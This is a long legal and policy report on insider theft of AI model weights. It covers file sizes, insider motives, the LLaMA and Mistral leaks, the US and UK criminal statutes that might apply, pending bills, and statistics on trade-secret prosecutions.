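# Can Criminal Law Deter Insiders from Stealing AI Model Weights?

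## What are model weights, and how could an insider take them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial neural network learns in training and then uses in everything it does. A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude converts text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. In its simplest form a layer computes

y = Wx + b

where x is the incoming list, y the outgoing one, W a table of weights and b a list of further learned numbers, the biases. The last layer yields a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training begins with random values and nudges them, many times over, towards better predictions of the training text. When it ends, the developer saves the final values in a set of files. In ordinary usage "the weights" covers the biases too, and each single number is a parameter.

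Whoever holds a copy of these files can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their best models private and sell only access to the models. Customers send text to the company's servers and get text back, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. But people have to train, test and serve the models, so some employees, contractors and business partners work within reach of the files. These people are insiders, meaning that their job or contract gives them legitimate access to an organisation's systems, offices or information. Exfiltration means moving information out of the organisation's control without permission. The barriers to an insider exfiltrating weights are the threat of prosecution and technical controls that make copying difficult or visible.

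### Why a copy is worth so much

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is the fullest public account of the problem. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They argue that a model's weights are the product of the computing power, training data and improvements in method that its developer paid for, all of which a rival would need to match the model honestly. The report cites training costs of 78 million US dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, which an expert might infer from the weights.

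Running a model costs far less than training it. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so the 78 million dollars would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. But running a very large model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer published the weights in July 2026, needs at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) working together, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. A company or a government could use a stolen model of that size at once, but an employee acting alone would struggle to use it at all. The buyer, or the new employer, is therefore an important part of most plausible thefts.

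A stolen copy also runs without supervision, because a developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts only on its own servers. In an interview with VentureBeat in late 2023, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, estimated that he spent almost half his working time protecting "that one file". He worried less about lost intellectual property than about criminals, terrorists or states getting hold of the technology.

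Not everyone accepted this. The same article quotes a policy brief from researchers at Stanford and Princeton who saw little evidence, at the time, that openly available weights added much to existing risks. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, thought it was "too late" to worry about leaks because open models were catching up so fast. The objection has some force. Nobody needs to steal an open model such as Kimi K3, and a stolen model's value depends on how far it is ahead of the best one anybody can download, a lead that shrinks with time. But the objection applies much less to the newest closed models, which are the ones a thief would want.

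Once weights leave the owner's systems, nobody can get them back. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and every further copy is as good as the first. A court can order a thief to delete the files but cannot establish that no other copy exists. Unauthorised use of a model is a much smaller loss. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model restricted to about 40 companies, through a supplier's systems. If that happened, the intruders could use the model only until their access was closed, and that access alone would not have given them the weights.

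### How big the file is

The size of the file follows from two numbers, how many parameters the model has and how many bytes each one takes up:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. Developers often use two bytes per parameter, which brings the total to two terabytes. They can also round each parameter to four bits, or half a byte, which brings it down to half a terabyte but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. This rounding is called quantisation.

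Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The download is 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of release. The entire model would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive, an ordinary consumer product that fits in a pocket. Transferring it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half hours.

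A terabyte is small enough for an insider to carry out of the building, but large enough that the company could notice it being copied. Two thousand pages of plain text take up less than ten megabytes, under a hundred-thousandth of a terabyte, and can leave a company's network among the day's emails. Sending a terabyte takes several hours at full speed, which the company can detect if somebody is monitoring outgoing traffic. For this reason, RAND considers the size of frontier models (the most capable of their time) an advantage for the defender. RAND also points out that most people who use the weights in their work never need to read the whole file. They only need to run the model, and the company can let them do that without letting them copy it.

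An insider could steal weights mostly in the same ways employees steal other files: by uploading them to a personal cloud account, copying them to a drive plugged into a machine that can read them, or passing on a copy that the company provided for a legitimate purpose. RAND lists about 40 distinct ways to attack a company's weights, including break-ins, stolen passwords and tampering with suppliers. Many of these serve to give an outsider the access that an insider already has.

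### Documents, know-how and distillation

AI companies can lose valuable things without losing weights, and news reports often run the different losses together.

Documents and source code are the most common targets of theft. In May 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP took 450 repositories of code and training data from the French developer Mistral AI and threatened to publish them unless somebody bought them, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). A competitor can learn how to build a model from stolen code and design papers, but it must still pay for the training run, and it gains little if the design is a year old by the time the run finishes. If it has the weights, it can use the model immediately.

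Know-how is even harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the methods and tricks that improve AI systems. Such an insight is usually spread across code, messages and people's heads, with no single file that a company could lock away. Some insights can be picked up from one short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An engineer who changes jobs takes much of this knowledge along without copying anything, and may not know where general skill ends and the old employer's secrets begin. But nobody can memorise a trillion parameters, so anyone who leaves with the weights has made a copy on some machine at a specific time.

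Distillation doesn't require an insider. The distiller asks a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The new model imitates the original, more or less closely, but contains none of its weights. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba of doing this on an "industrial" scale. Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. China's embassy in Washington rejected the agencies' charge. The US Treasury Secretary threatened the companies with sanctions, which would do nothing about a disloyal employee. Distillation still matters to insider theft because a rival that can get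 a fair imitation by querying a model has less reason to pay someone for the original.

### Five kinds of insider

People take things from their employers for different reasons, and the prospect of prison will deter some more than others. Most of the insiders companies fear fall into five types.

- The employee moving to a rival or founding a company wants a head start. OpenAI accuses a former employee of this: according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, the company alleges that the person sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the product to Apple. The files concerned hardware, not weights.
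- The seller wants money and has no particular attachment to the buyer, who may be a competitor, a criminal group or a state working through a middleman.
- The recruit of a foreign state acts for a government, out of loyalty, for pay or for both, and may have somewhere to go afterwards.
- The person under coercion would rather not do it. Someone has threatened to expose a secret, or to harm relatives who live within reach of a foreign security service.
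- The discloser acts from conviction. One discloser may believe that powerful models should belong to everybody, another that the public must learn of a danger which the company is hiding. Only the first has an obvious reason to take weights. The second can usually make the case with documents.

These kinds overlap. An engineer may plan a start-up and also take a foreign government's money for it, and someone who began as a willing recruit may later find that they aren't allowed to leave.

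A recent arrest at OpenAI shows how little an outsider can tell about motive at first. On September 30, 2026, staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer and Saudi national (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The complaint did not explain what he wanted with the recordings. Six weeks later, prosecutors alleged that he had ties to the Saudi government, had uploaded files to Dropbox, and had photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). If prosecutors can prove all this, he comes close to the third kind. OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated weights.

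### The Llama and Mistral leaks

Weights have leaked through people with authorised access at least once and probably twice. Both cases are old by the field's standards, and in both the copy leaked from outside the developer's own offices.

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights, under a noncommercial licence, to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later a 4chan user posted a link to the files on BitTorrent, where downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the files contained four models, of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the largest takes up about 130 gigabytes. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first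 public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model. Meta did not deny the leak, and a spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Press reports did not identify the person who first passed the files on.

Meta sent a copyright takedown request to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The repository in question went offline, but the torrents stayed up. In June two members of the U.S. Senate (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive that the model was now available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight". They criticized the company rather than the leaker, arguing that Meta should have known that files sent out on such terms would spread. That criticism is fair, because every approved researcher held a complete copy and only a promise kept them from sharing it.

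The second leak came in January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model of unknown origin on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People who tried it found that it came close to GPT-4 on one common test. Within days Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. (A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copy.) According to VentureBeat, Mensch left a comment under the files suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not ask for them to be taken down.

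RAND cites press reports of these two leaks in counting "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model of its day leaked permanently. The Mistral leaker fits the definition of an insider well, since the person's employer had the model by agreement. Whether the LLaMA leaker fits depends on who it was. Enthusiasm seems a likelier motive than money in both cases because the files were posted for free, which would put both leakers closest to the discloser. Neither leak is much evidence of how a company would react to losing a model it had meant to keep. Meta had already given its weights to outsiders, and it released the weights of the successor, Llama 2, for general download that July.

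### Has anyone faced prosecution for taking weights?

English-language news and web searches in early December 2026 found no criminal charge against anyone for taking the weights of a frontier model. These searches would miss a sealed indictment and might miss a case that only the Chinese or Korean press had covered.

The closest American cases concern things other than model weights. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was tried over more than two thousand pages of confidential documents that he had uploaded to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. An early 2026 indictment in Silicon Valley involves photographs of company secrets that were later opened on a defendant's personal device in Iran, according to the department. In the OpenAI case, the charge at the time of arrest was interception of conversations, according to the department's *Saudi National Arrested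 for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

The lack of prosecutions for stealing model weights doesn't show that the law deters insiders. Fear of prison may have kept them honest, but there would also be no prosecutions if the files were too well guarded to copy, if thefts had gone unnoticed, or if a company had noticed a theft and preferred not to tell its investors. Nothing on the public record shows which explanation is correct. Evidence on whether prosecution deters this kind of theft has to come from related thefts of documents, source code and industrial designs, which prosecutors have pursued for decades.

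## Which crimes would taking model weights be?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in California copies a checkpoint (the weights as saved at some point in training) to a personal drive and starts work at a rival a week later. No federal statute specifically addresses that act. Prosecutors would have to use laws that Congress wrote with blueprints, hacked computers and stolen goods in mind. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 fits best. Before that Act, trade secrets were a matter for the states, and federal prosecutors relied on general laws such as those against fraud (Dreyfuss and Lobel, 2016, *Economic Espionage as Reality or Rhetoric*).

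### The two offences of the Economic Espionage Act

The lighter offence, theft of trade secrets, is section 1832 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Prosecutors must prove five things:

1. The information was a trade secret.
2. It concerned a product or service that was part of interstate or foreign commerce, or was meant to be.
3. The defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received it without authorisation. The list of acts is long and includes downloading, uploading and photographing. It also covers possessing a secret that the defendant knows somebody stole.
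4. The defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.
5. The defendant intended or knew that this would injure the owner.

The engineer's valid login is no defence to the third element, which concerns permission to copy the file. Permission to run a checkpoint does not include permission to take a copy home. The fourth and fifth elements depend on the engineer's state of mind. If the engineer planned to use the weights in the new job, the crime was complete when the engineer made the copy, even if the rival never received it. If the engineer only wanted a souvenir, there was no crime under this section.

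The fourth element also complicates a case against someone who posts weights online for free, as the LLaMA and Mistral leakers did. People who download a frontier model gain something of economic value, and the words "anyone other than the owner" are broad enough to include them. But prosecutors would have to prove that the leaker intended that gain, and a leaker who acted from conviction or enthusiasm could deny intending it.

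Economic espionage, section 1831, is a more serious offence than trade secret theft and in some ways a simpler one. It covers the same acts but does not require a link to commerce, an economic benefit or an injury to the owner. Prosecutors must instead prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government.

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
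| Intended benefit | Economic, to anyone but the owner | Of any kind, to a foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Injury to the owner | Defendant must intend it or know of it | Not an element |
| Link to commerce | An element | Not an element |
| Maximum for a person | 10 years in prison and a fine | 15 years in prison and a fine of 5 million dollars |
| Maximum for an organisation | 5 million dollars or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | 10 million dollars or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

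A foreign "instrumentality" can be a company, provided that a government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. In April 2025 the judge in the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, ruled that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft and that the defendant need not have disclosed anything to it, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The benefit could also be strategic or reputational. If our engineer's new employer were a private company in San Francisco, section 1831 would almost certainly not apply. If it were a laboratory that a foreign state sponsored, the charge would depend on whether the engineer intended or knew that the theft would benefit that state, which is often the hardest thing to prove.

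Under the general federal rule, a person convicted of the lighter offence can be fined up to 250,000 dollars, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. The rival company could face a larger fine if it knowingly accepted the file, because its maximum fine depends on the value of the secret, including the research costs it avoided by stealing it. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* cites a reported cost of more than 2 billion dollars to develop GPT-5. A company that avoided 2 billion dollars in research costs could be fined up to three times that amount, or 6 billion dollars.

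Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed crime. An engineer whom security staff stopped halfway through the transfer would therefore face the same ten-year maximum. Conspiracy requires an agreement and at least one act by a conspirator to carry it out. Dreyfuss and Lobel are troubled that, because attempts and conspiracies count, people can be criminally liable over information that was never really secret.

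Under 18 U.S.C. § 1837, the Act applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if anyone committed an act in furtherance of the crime in the United States. Copying the checkpoint in California would meet the second condition, whatever the engineer's nationality and wherever the file went next. If the engineer had left the country, prosecutors would still have to secure their return for trial.

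### Are weights a trade secret?

Every charge under the Act depends on the first element, that the information is a trade secret. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, in any form. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

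Model weights as a class would probably qualify as trade secrets, even though a person could learn little from reading a trillion numbers. Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) lists weights among the things an AI developer can protect this way, and notes that trade-secret protection can extend even to purely mathematical concepts, which patents and copyright have historically not covered. No prosecution over a frontier model is publicly known, so no criminal court has had to decide whether such a model's weights are a trade secret. A particular set of weights might still fail to qualify for one of several reasons.

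#### Secrecy when anyone can query the model

Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) reports that some courts have refused trade secret protection to software features that were plainly visible to users who had not promised confidentiality. That reasoning would be a problem for a chatbot's menu layout, but not for its weights. The millions of people who use ChatGPT and Claude every day see only the output, never the weights or the architecture, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes of Anthropic's model Fable.

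The better objection is based on distillation, which means training a competing model on the original model's output. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering from "improper means", so a defendant could argue that rivals can lawfully work out whatever is valuable in the model by querying it. But developers' terms of use usually forbid distillation, and courts give such terms great deference, according to Written Description. More importantly for an insider case, distillation does not yield the original weights, so it does not make the file itself readily ascertainable.

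#### Independent economic value

A current frontier model easily meets the Act's value requirement, since a competitor would otherwise have to spend heavily to match it. An old checkpoint is less certain. If anybody can download a better model for free, a defence lawyer could fairly question what a rival would gain from the stolen one. The prosecution would answer that the Act also covers "potential" value, and that even a weak checkpoint may show a competitor how training went. The jury would decide, and the answer could change within months as open models improve.

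#### Reasonable measures

Congress did not define the term. Dreyfuss and Lobel found that state courts applying similar wording disagreed: some required considerable effort from the owner, while others accepted cheap precautions. They argue that this vagueness deters people from legitimate exchanges because no one can be sure what the law prohibits. That concern is valid for an engineer's know-how but much weaker for a terabyte file, which no one takes by accident.

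Model weights are a trade secret only if the company took reasonable measures to keep them secret, and it is uncertain what counts as reasonable. *Reasonable Cybersecurity Measures* (2025) proposes a framework to help judges and juries assess technical precautions, on the ground that details of cybersecurity can change the legal answer. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) adds that, because of AI, precautions that once sufficed may no longer do so. A developer that gave a few dozen people access to the weights, made them sign confidentiality agreements and logged their activity would very probably meet the standard. One that left the checkpoint on a shared drive open to every employee would give the engineer's lawyer an argument that it had not. The precautions don't have to be perfect, because if every successful theft proved them inadequate, nobody could ever be guilty.

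#### After a leak or an open release

A developer that publishes its weights gives up the trade secret, so copying an open model such as Kimi K3 cannot be trade-secret theft. If a company fine-tunes an open model (trains it further on its own data) and keeps the new weights private, those weights can be a trade secret.

If someone takes the weights and leaks them, publication does not undo the crime of taking a secret. It is less clear whether people who download the file afterwards are also taking a secret. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, which federal courts in California use, requires information to be "actually secret". Since 2016 the test has been whether people who could profit from the information know it or could readily find it out. Before that, the test referred to "the public", so information that had spread only among competitors was more likely to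 still count as secret.

California's courts faced a similar problem in a civil case, *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*. Hundreds of websites had posted a program for decrypting DVDs, which the association said was derived from a stolen secret. In 2004 a state appeals court refused to uphold an order against one person who had reposted the program, because by then the information had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. By the same reasoning, prosecutors could have charged whoever first leaked LLaMA, if the other elements of the crime were present, but would have struggled to charge the thousandth person to download the torrent.

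### Computer fraud after Van Buren

Trade-secret theft can also break other federal laws, and the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* gives the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 as an example. The Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. A basic first offence of obtaining information carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the motive was financial gain.

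In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court put most insiders beyond the reach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on exceeding authorised access, even though the ban sounds made for them. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database only for police work. The justices held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded authorised access. A person does that only by obtaining information from parts of a computer, such as files or folders, that are off limits to them. Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is not enough. The majority feared that the government's reading would make criminals of employees who broke company policy by checking the news on a work laptop.

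Our engineer therefore commits no computer fraud by copying a checkpoint that the job gave them access to. They probably do commit it if they use a colleague's password to copy a file from a folder closed to their own account. The Court left open whether a written policy alone can put a file off limits or whether it takes a technical barrier. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to bring such cases only where code or configuration, rather than a contract or an employee policy, closed off part of the computer. A company that wants this charge available has to restrict access with technical controls as well as written policies.

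State law fills part of the gap. Section 502 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer and, without permission, copy data from it. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the access itself need not be unauthorised. The charge therefore fits the engineer well, though the maximum penalty is three years' imprisonment.

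### Stolen property after Aleynikov

The National Stolen Property Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to move stolen "goods, wares, merchandise" worth 5,000 dollars or more across a state or national border. The leading case on software is close to our example. On his last day at Goldman Sachs in 2009, the programmer Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of source code for the bank's high-speed trading system to a server in Germany. He was about to join a start-up building a competing system. A jury convicted him under the stolen-property law and the Economic Espionage Act, and the judge sentenced him to just over eight years.

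In 2012 the federal appeals court in New York threw out both convictions. The court held that electronically transmitted source code is not "goods", because the thief takes no physical object and the owner still has the original. It rejected the trade-secret conviction because the law at the time required the secret to relate to a product "produced for or placed in" commerce, and Goldman had never meant to sell or license its trading system.

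Congress fixed the second defect later that year by replacing those words in section 1832 with the current wording, which refers to a product or service used in commerce or intended for such use. Without the change, someone who took weights that a company kept for its own use could have raised the same defence. The current wording clearly covers a model that the company sells through an API and an unreleased checkpoint of a model that it intends to sell.

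The amendment did not change the stolen-property law, so a digital copy of weights still isn't "goods" in New York's federal courts. But the law can apply when someone takes a physical object. In 2013 the same court upheld the conviction of Samarth Agrawal, who had printed out another bank's trading code and carried the paper home. Weights are far too large to print, but an engineer who took a company drive containing them would have taken a physical object. The charge is much weaker in our example because the drive is the engineer's own.

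After Aleynikov's acquittal, New York prosecutors charged him under state law, which the Economic Espionage Act leaves in force. They accused him of making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material. In 2018 the state's highest court upheld his conviction, reasoning that code stored on a hard drive takes up physical space.

### Wire fraud

Wire fraud carries up to 20 years, twice the maximum for theft of trade secrets. It is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using an interstate communication such as an email or a download. Dreyfuss and Lobel cite *Carpenter v. United States*, a 1987 Supreme Court ruling that applied the mail and wire fraud laws to the misuse of an employer's confidential information. The case concerned a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who passed on the contents of his column before publication so that others could trade on them. The Court treated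 the newspaper's confidential information as property and found that he had deceived the newspaper by pretending to be a loyal employee while giving that information away.

Wire fraud appeals to prosecutors because they need not prove that the weights are a trade secret, but they must prove deception and the use of an interstate wire communication. The case looks reasonable if an engineer signed a leaving form falsely stating that they had kept no company files, or used a false pretext to download the checkpoint from a data centre in another state. If they copied the weights onto a drive plugged into a machine in the next room without telling anyone, there may have been no interstate communication, and the only deception would be the silence of an employee who owed the company loyalty.

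### Export controls

Export law punishes sending controlled technology abroad without a licence. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a million-dollar fine. Under the "deemed export" rule, which Lawfare describes, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving an employee direct access to weights is probably such a release, but letting a customer query the model probably is not.

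It is confusing whether export controls cover model weights at all. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued what is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the Federal Register, it added a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule exempted all open-weight models and any closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

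Companies were to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier the department, under a new administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department had never completed the rescission, though many accounts treat the rule as gone. As of May 2026 the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Pillsbury warned clients that the rule remained legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case. A prosecution under a rule that officials have publicly promised not to enforce would face serious objections of fairness, so the rule is little threat to an insider for now.

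The department then went further than the old rule had. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department withdrew the controls within weeks, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. The episode shows how quickly the government can put a company's weights under export control.

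Export law doesn't help against an American engineer who takes model weights to an American rival in the same city, as long as no foreign national there obtains them. Export law and sanctions become important when the buyer is foreign.

### Bills in Congress

Three bills from 2026 come close to addressing the theft of model weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) targets distillation, although its opening findings list model weights among the things that foreign rivals are acquiring. It defines a "model extraction attack" in terms of querying a model, and provides for a public list of offenders, trade restrictions and sanctions on foreign entities in response. It creates no new offence for an employee who copies a weights file. A House committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI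 Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports its aim but wants changes to protect legitimate research. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

The Senate's version, which PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act* summarises, takes much the same approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with weights more directly and classes their exfiltration as a "critical safety incident", but the definition is part of a scheme for overseeing developers and does not make exfiltration a crime. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill, introduced in July, as pending in committee. Any of the three bills not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

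### The British offence

In Britain, section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to obtain, copy, keep or disclose a trade secret without authorisation, either for a foreign power or with the intention of benefiting one. The maximum sentence is 14 years. It is enough that the person ought reasonably to have known that they had no authority. To count as a trade secret, the information must be of a kind that one would expect its owner to protect, whether or not the owner actually did. An engineer who copied weights from a London laboratory for a foreign state therefore could not use the American defence that the laboratory had failed to protect them.

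But the section applies only when a foreign power is involved, and English law has no general crime of stealing trade secrets. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a court held that a student who had obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it, because information is not property that can be stolen. If our engineer moved between two private companies in London, prosecutors would have to try a charge such as fraud by abuse of position, and the old employer would probably have to rely on a civil lawsuit.

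## How often are trade-secret thieves prosecuted, convicted and jailed?

American prosecutors can choose among many laws when an insider takes a secret, but they have brought few cases. Several things have to happen before a thief goes to prison. The owner has to notice the theft and report it, prosecutors have to file charges and win, and a judge has to choose prison over probation. The risk that a thief runs at the outset is the product of these steps:

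P(prison) = P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(charged) × P(convicted) × P(prison sentence)

Each probability is conditional on the case having passed the previous step. The United States has reasonable data on the last two probabilities, very little on the third, and little more than guesses for the first two.

### Thefts that nobody notices or reports

Nobody knows how many trade secrets insiders take in a year. The existing estimates are of financial losses. In 2017 the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group, estimated that trade-secret theft costs the United States between $180 billion and $540 billion a year, or 1 to 3 percent of the economy. The range is so wide that the estimate is a guess, and it can't be converted into a number of thieves.

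Owners can miss a theft even when their security is good. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2012), a study of the first 124 or so cases under the Act, describes the case of Hanjuan Jin, an engineer at Motorola. On her first day back from more than a year of medical leave, she downloaded thousands of confidential documents, few of which concerned her own work. Motorola had guards, cameras, restricted access and staff training, but it might never have known about the theft if officers at a Chicago airport had not found the material as she was about to fly to Beijing. They searched her only because she gave evasive answers about how much cash she was carrying.

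Companies that do notice a theft often keep quiet, because they fear bad publicity and further thefts if the news gets out. DuPont, Dow Chemical, Corning, Lockheed and Boeing each appear more than once among the victims in court records, while many companies of similar size with equally valuable secrets don't appear at all. Bloomberg Law suggests that these five were better at discovering thefts and more willing to report them. If so, the records reflect which companies report thefts at least as much as which companies suffer them.

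In more than 90 percent of the prosecutions, the defendant was an insider, the kind of thief this report is about. Many took the material shortly before leaving. Source code was the most commonly stolen material, with 17 cases.

### How many cases prosecutors bring

For the first five years of the Economic Espionage Act, the Attorney General's office had to approve every prosecution, because worried members of Congress had insisted on it. Prosecutors brought 11 cases in that time, according to Dreyfuss and Lobel. By September 2012 the total had reached about 124, only nine of them for economic espionage, the more serious offence. That is fewer than eight cases a year across 94 federal prosecutors' offices, more than half of which had never brought one. The office for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley and San Francisco's AI companies, had brought 24, three times as many as any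 other.

Prosecutions have increased modestly since then. Dreyfuss and Lobel wrote in 2016 that prosecutions had risen more than 30 percent above the 2012 rate, but the base was so small that this meant a handful of extra cases. The Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic organisation, later counted 190 cases against 276 people between 1996 and 2020, or about eight cases a year.

More recent figures are hard to find because the obvious official tables do not list trade-secret theft separately. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Attorneys' Annual Statistical Report* for fiscal year 2024 gives figures for copyright infringement and counterfeit goods, but not for trade-secret theft. Those related crimes give some idea of scale. Prosecutors received 58 counterfeiting matters that year and filed 30 cases, while they received ten copyright matters and filed none.

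Published sentencing data also don't show how many people are sentenced for stealing trade secrets. In fiscal year 2025, federal judges sentenced 4,804 people under the guideline for theft, property destruction and fraud, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Economic Offenses Section*. That guideline covers trade-secret theft, but the published tables don't count it separately. The closest available count is in *What Does Federal Economic Crime Really Look Like?* Semisch (2019) sorted 6,068 people sentenced under the same guideline in 2017 into 29 types of crime and put eight under intellectual property. Some trade-secret cases may have been put under other headings, such as embezzlement and theft, so eight is not a reliable count of trade-secret thieves, but it suggests they are a small part of the federal caseload.

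Counts based on the Economic Espionage Act also miss people who plead guilty to a different crime. In 2019 Theodore Fasca, a director at the utility Dominion Energy, passed two companies' confidential bids for a power plant to a salesman at a rival bidder, Siemens Energy. The Office of the U.S. Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator's *Annual Intellectual Property Report to Congress* (2025) lists the case under trade-secret theft, but Fasca and the salesman both pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Only a more senior Siemens executive pleaded guilty to a trade-secret charge. In Semisch's data, more than half of all economic offenders were convicted under general statutes like the one on wire fraud.

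Trade-secret cases are scarce despite official interest in bringing them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *PRO IP Act Annual Report FY 2023* lists trade-secret theft and economic espionage among the department's priorities and describes a network of more than 270 prosecutors specially trained in computer and intellectual-property crime. The department told Congress that the FBI had 102 trade-secret investigations open at the end of September 2014, many times the number of cases that reached court in a typical year. Some of those investigations would have run for years, so the two figures don't give a charging rate, but many evidently ended without charges.

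Prosecutors bring few trade-secret cases partly because they have to master unfamiliar technology to prove a single theft. Bloomberg Law points out that the same effort could convict several other criminals. Many offices also have internal guidelines that weigh against prosecution if the victim can sue, and the victim of a trade-secret theft almost always can.

### Why a high conviction rate says little about a thief's risk

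Most defendants are convicted. In almost 85 percent of the cases that had finished by 2012, the defendant pleaded guilty, either to violating the Act or to another federal crime. Prosecutors or courts dropped the charges in about 10 percent. Twelve cases had gone to trial, and two ended in acquittal on every charge. At least five defendants had fled abroad.

That conviction rate is close to the average for all federal criminal cases, which was about 91 percent from 1997 to 2015, according to *Is racial bias to blame for the high number of Asian Americans*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article by a business adviser and a defence lawyer. In fiscal year 2024 the federal rate was a little over 93 percent. Of the 64,851 defendants whose cases ended that year, 60,545 were convicted and 208 were acquitted, and most of the rest had their cases dismissed.

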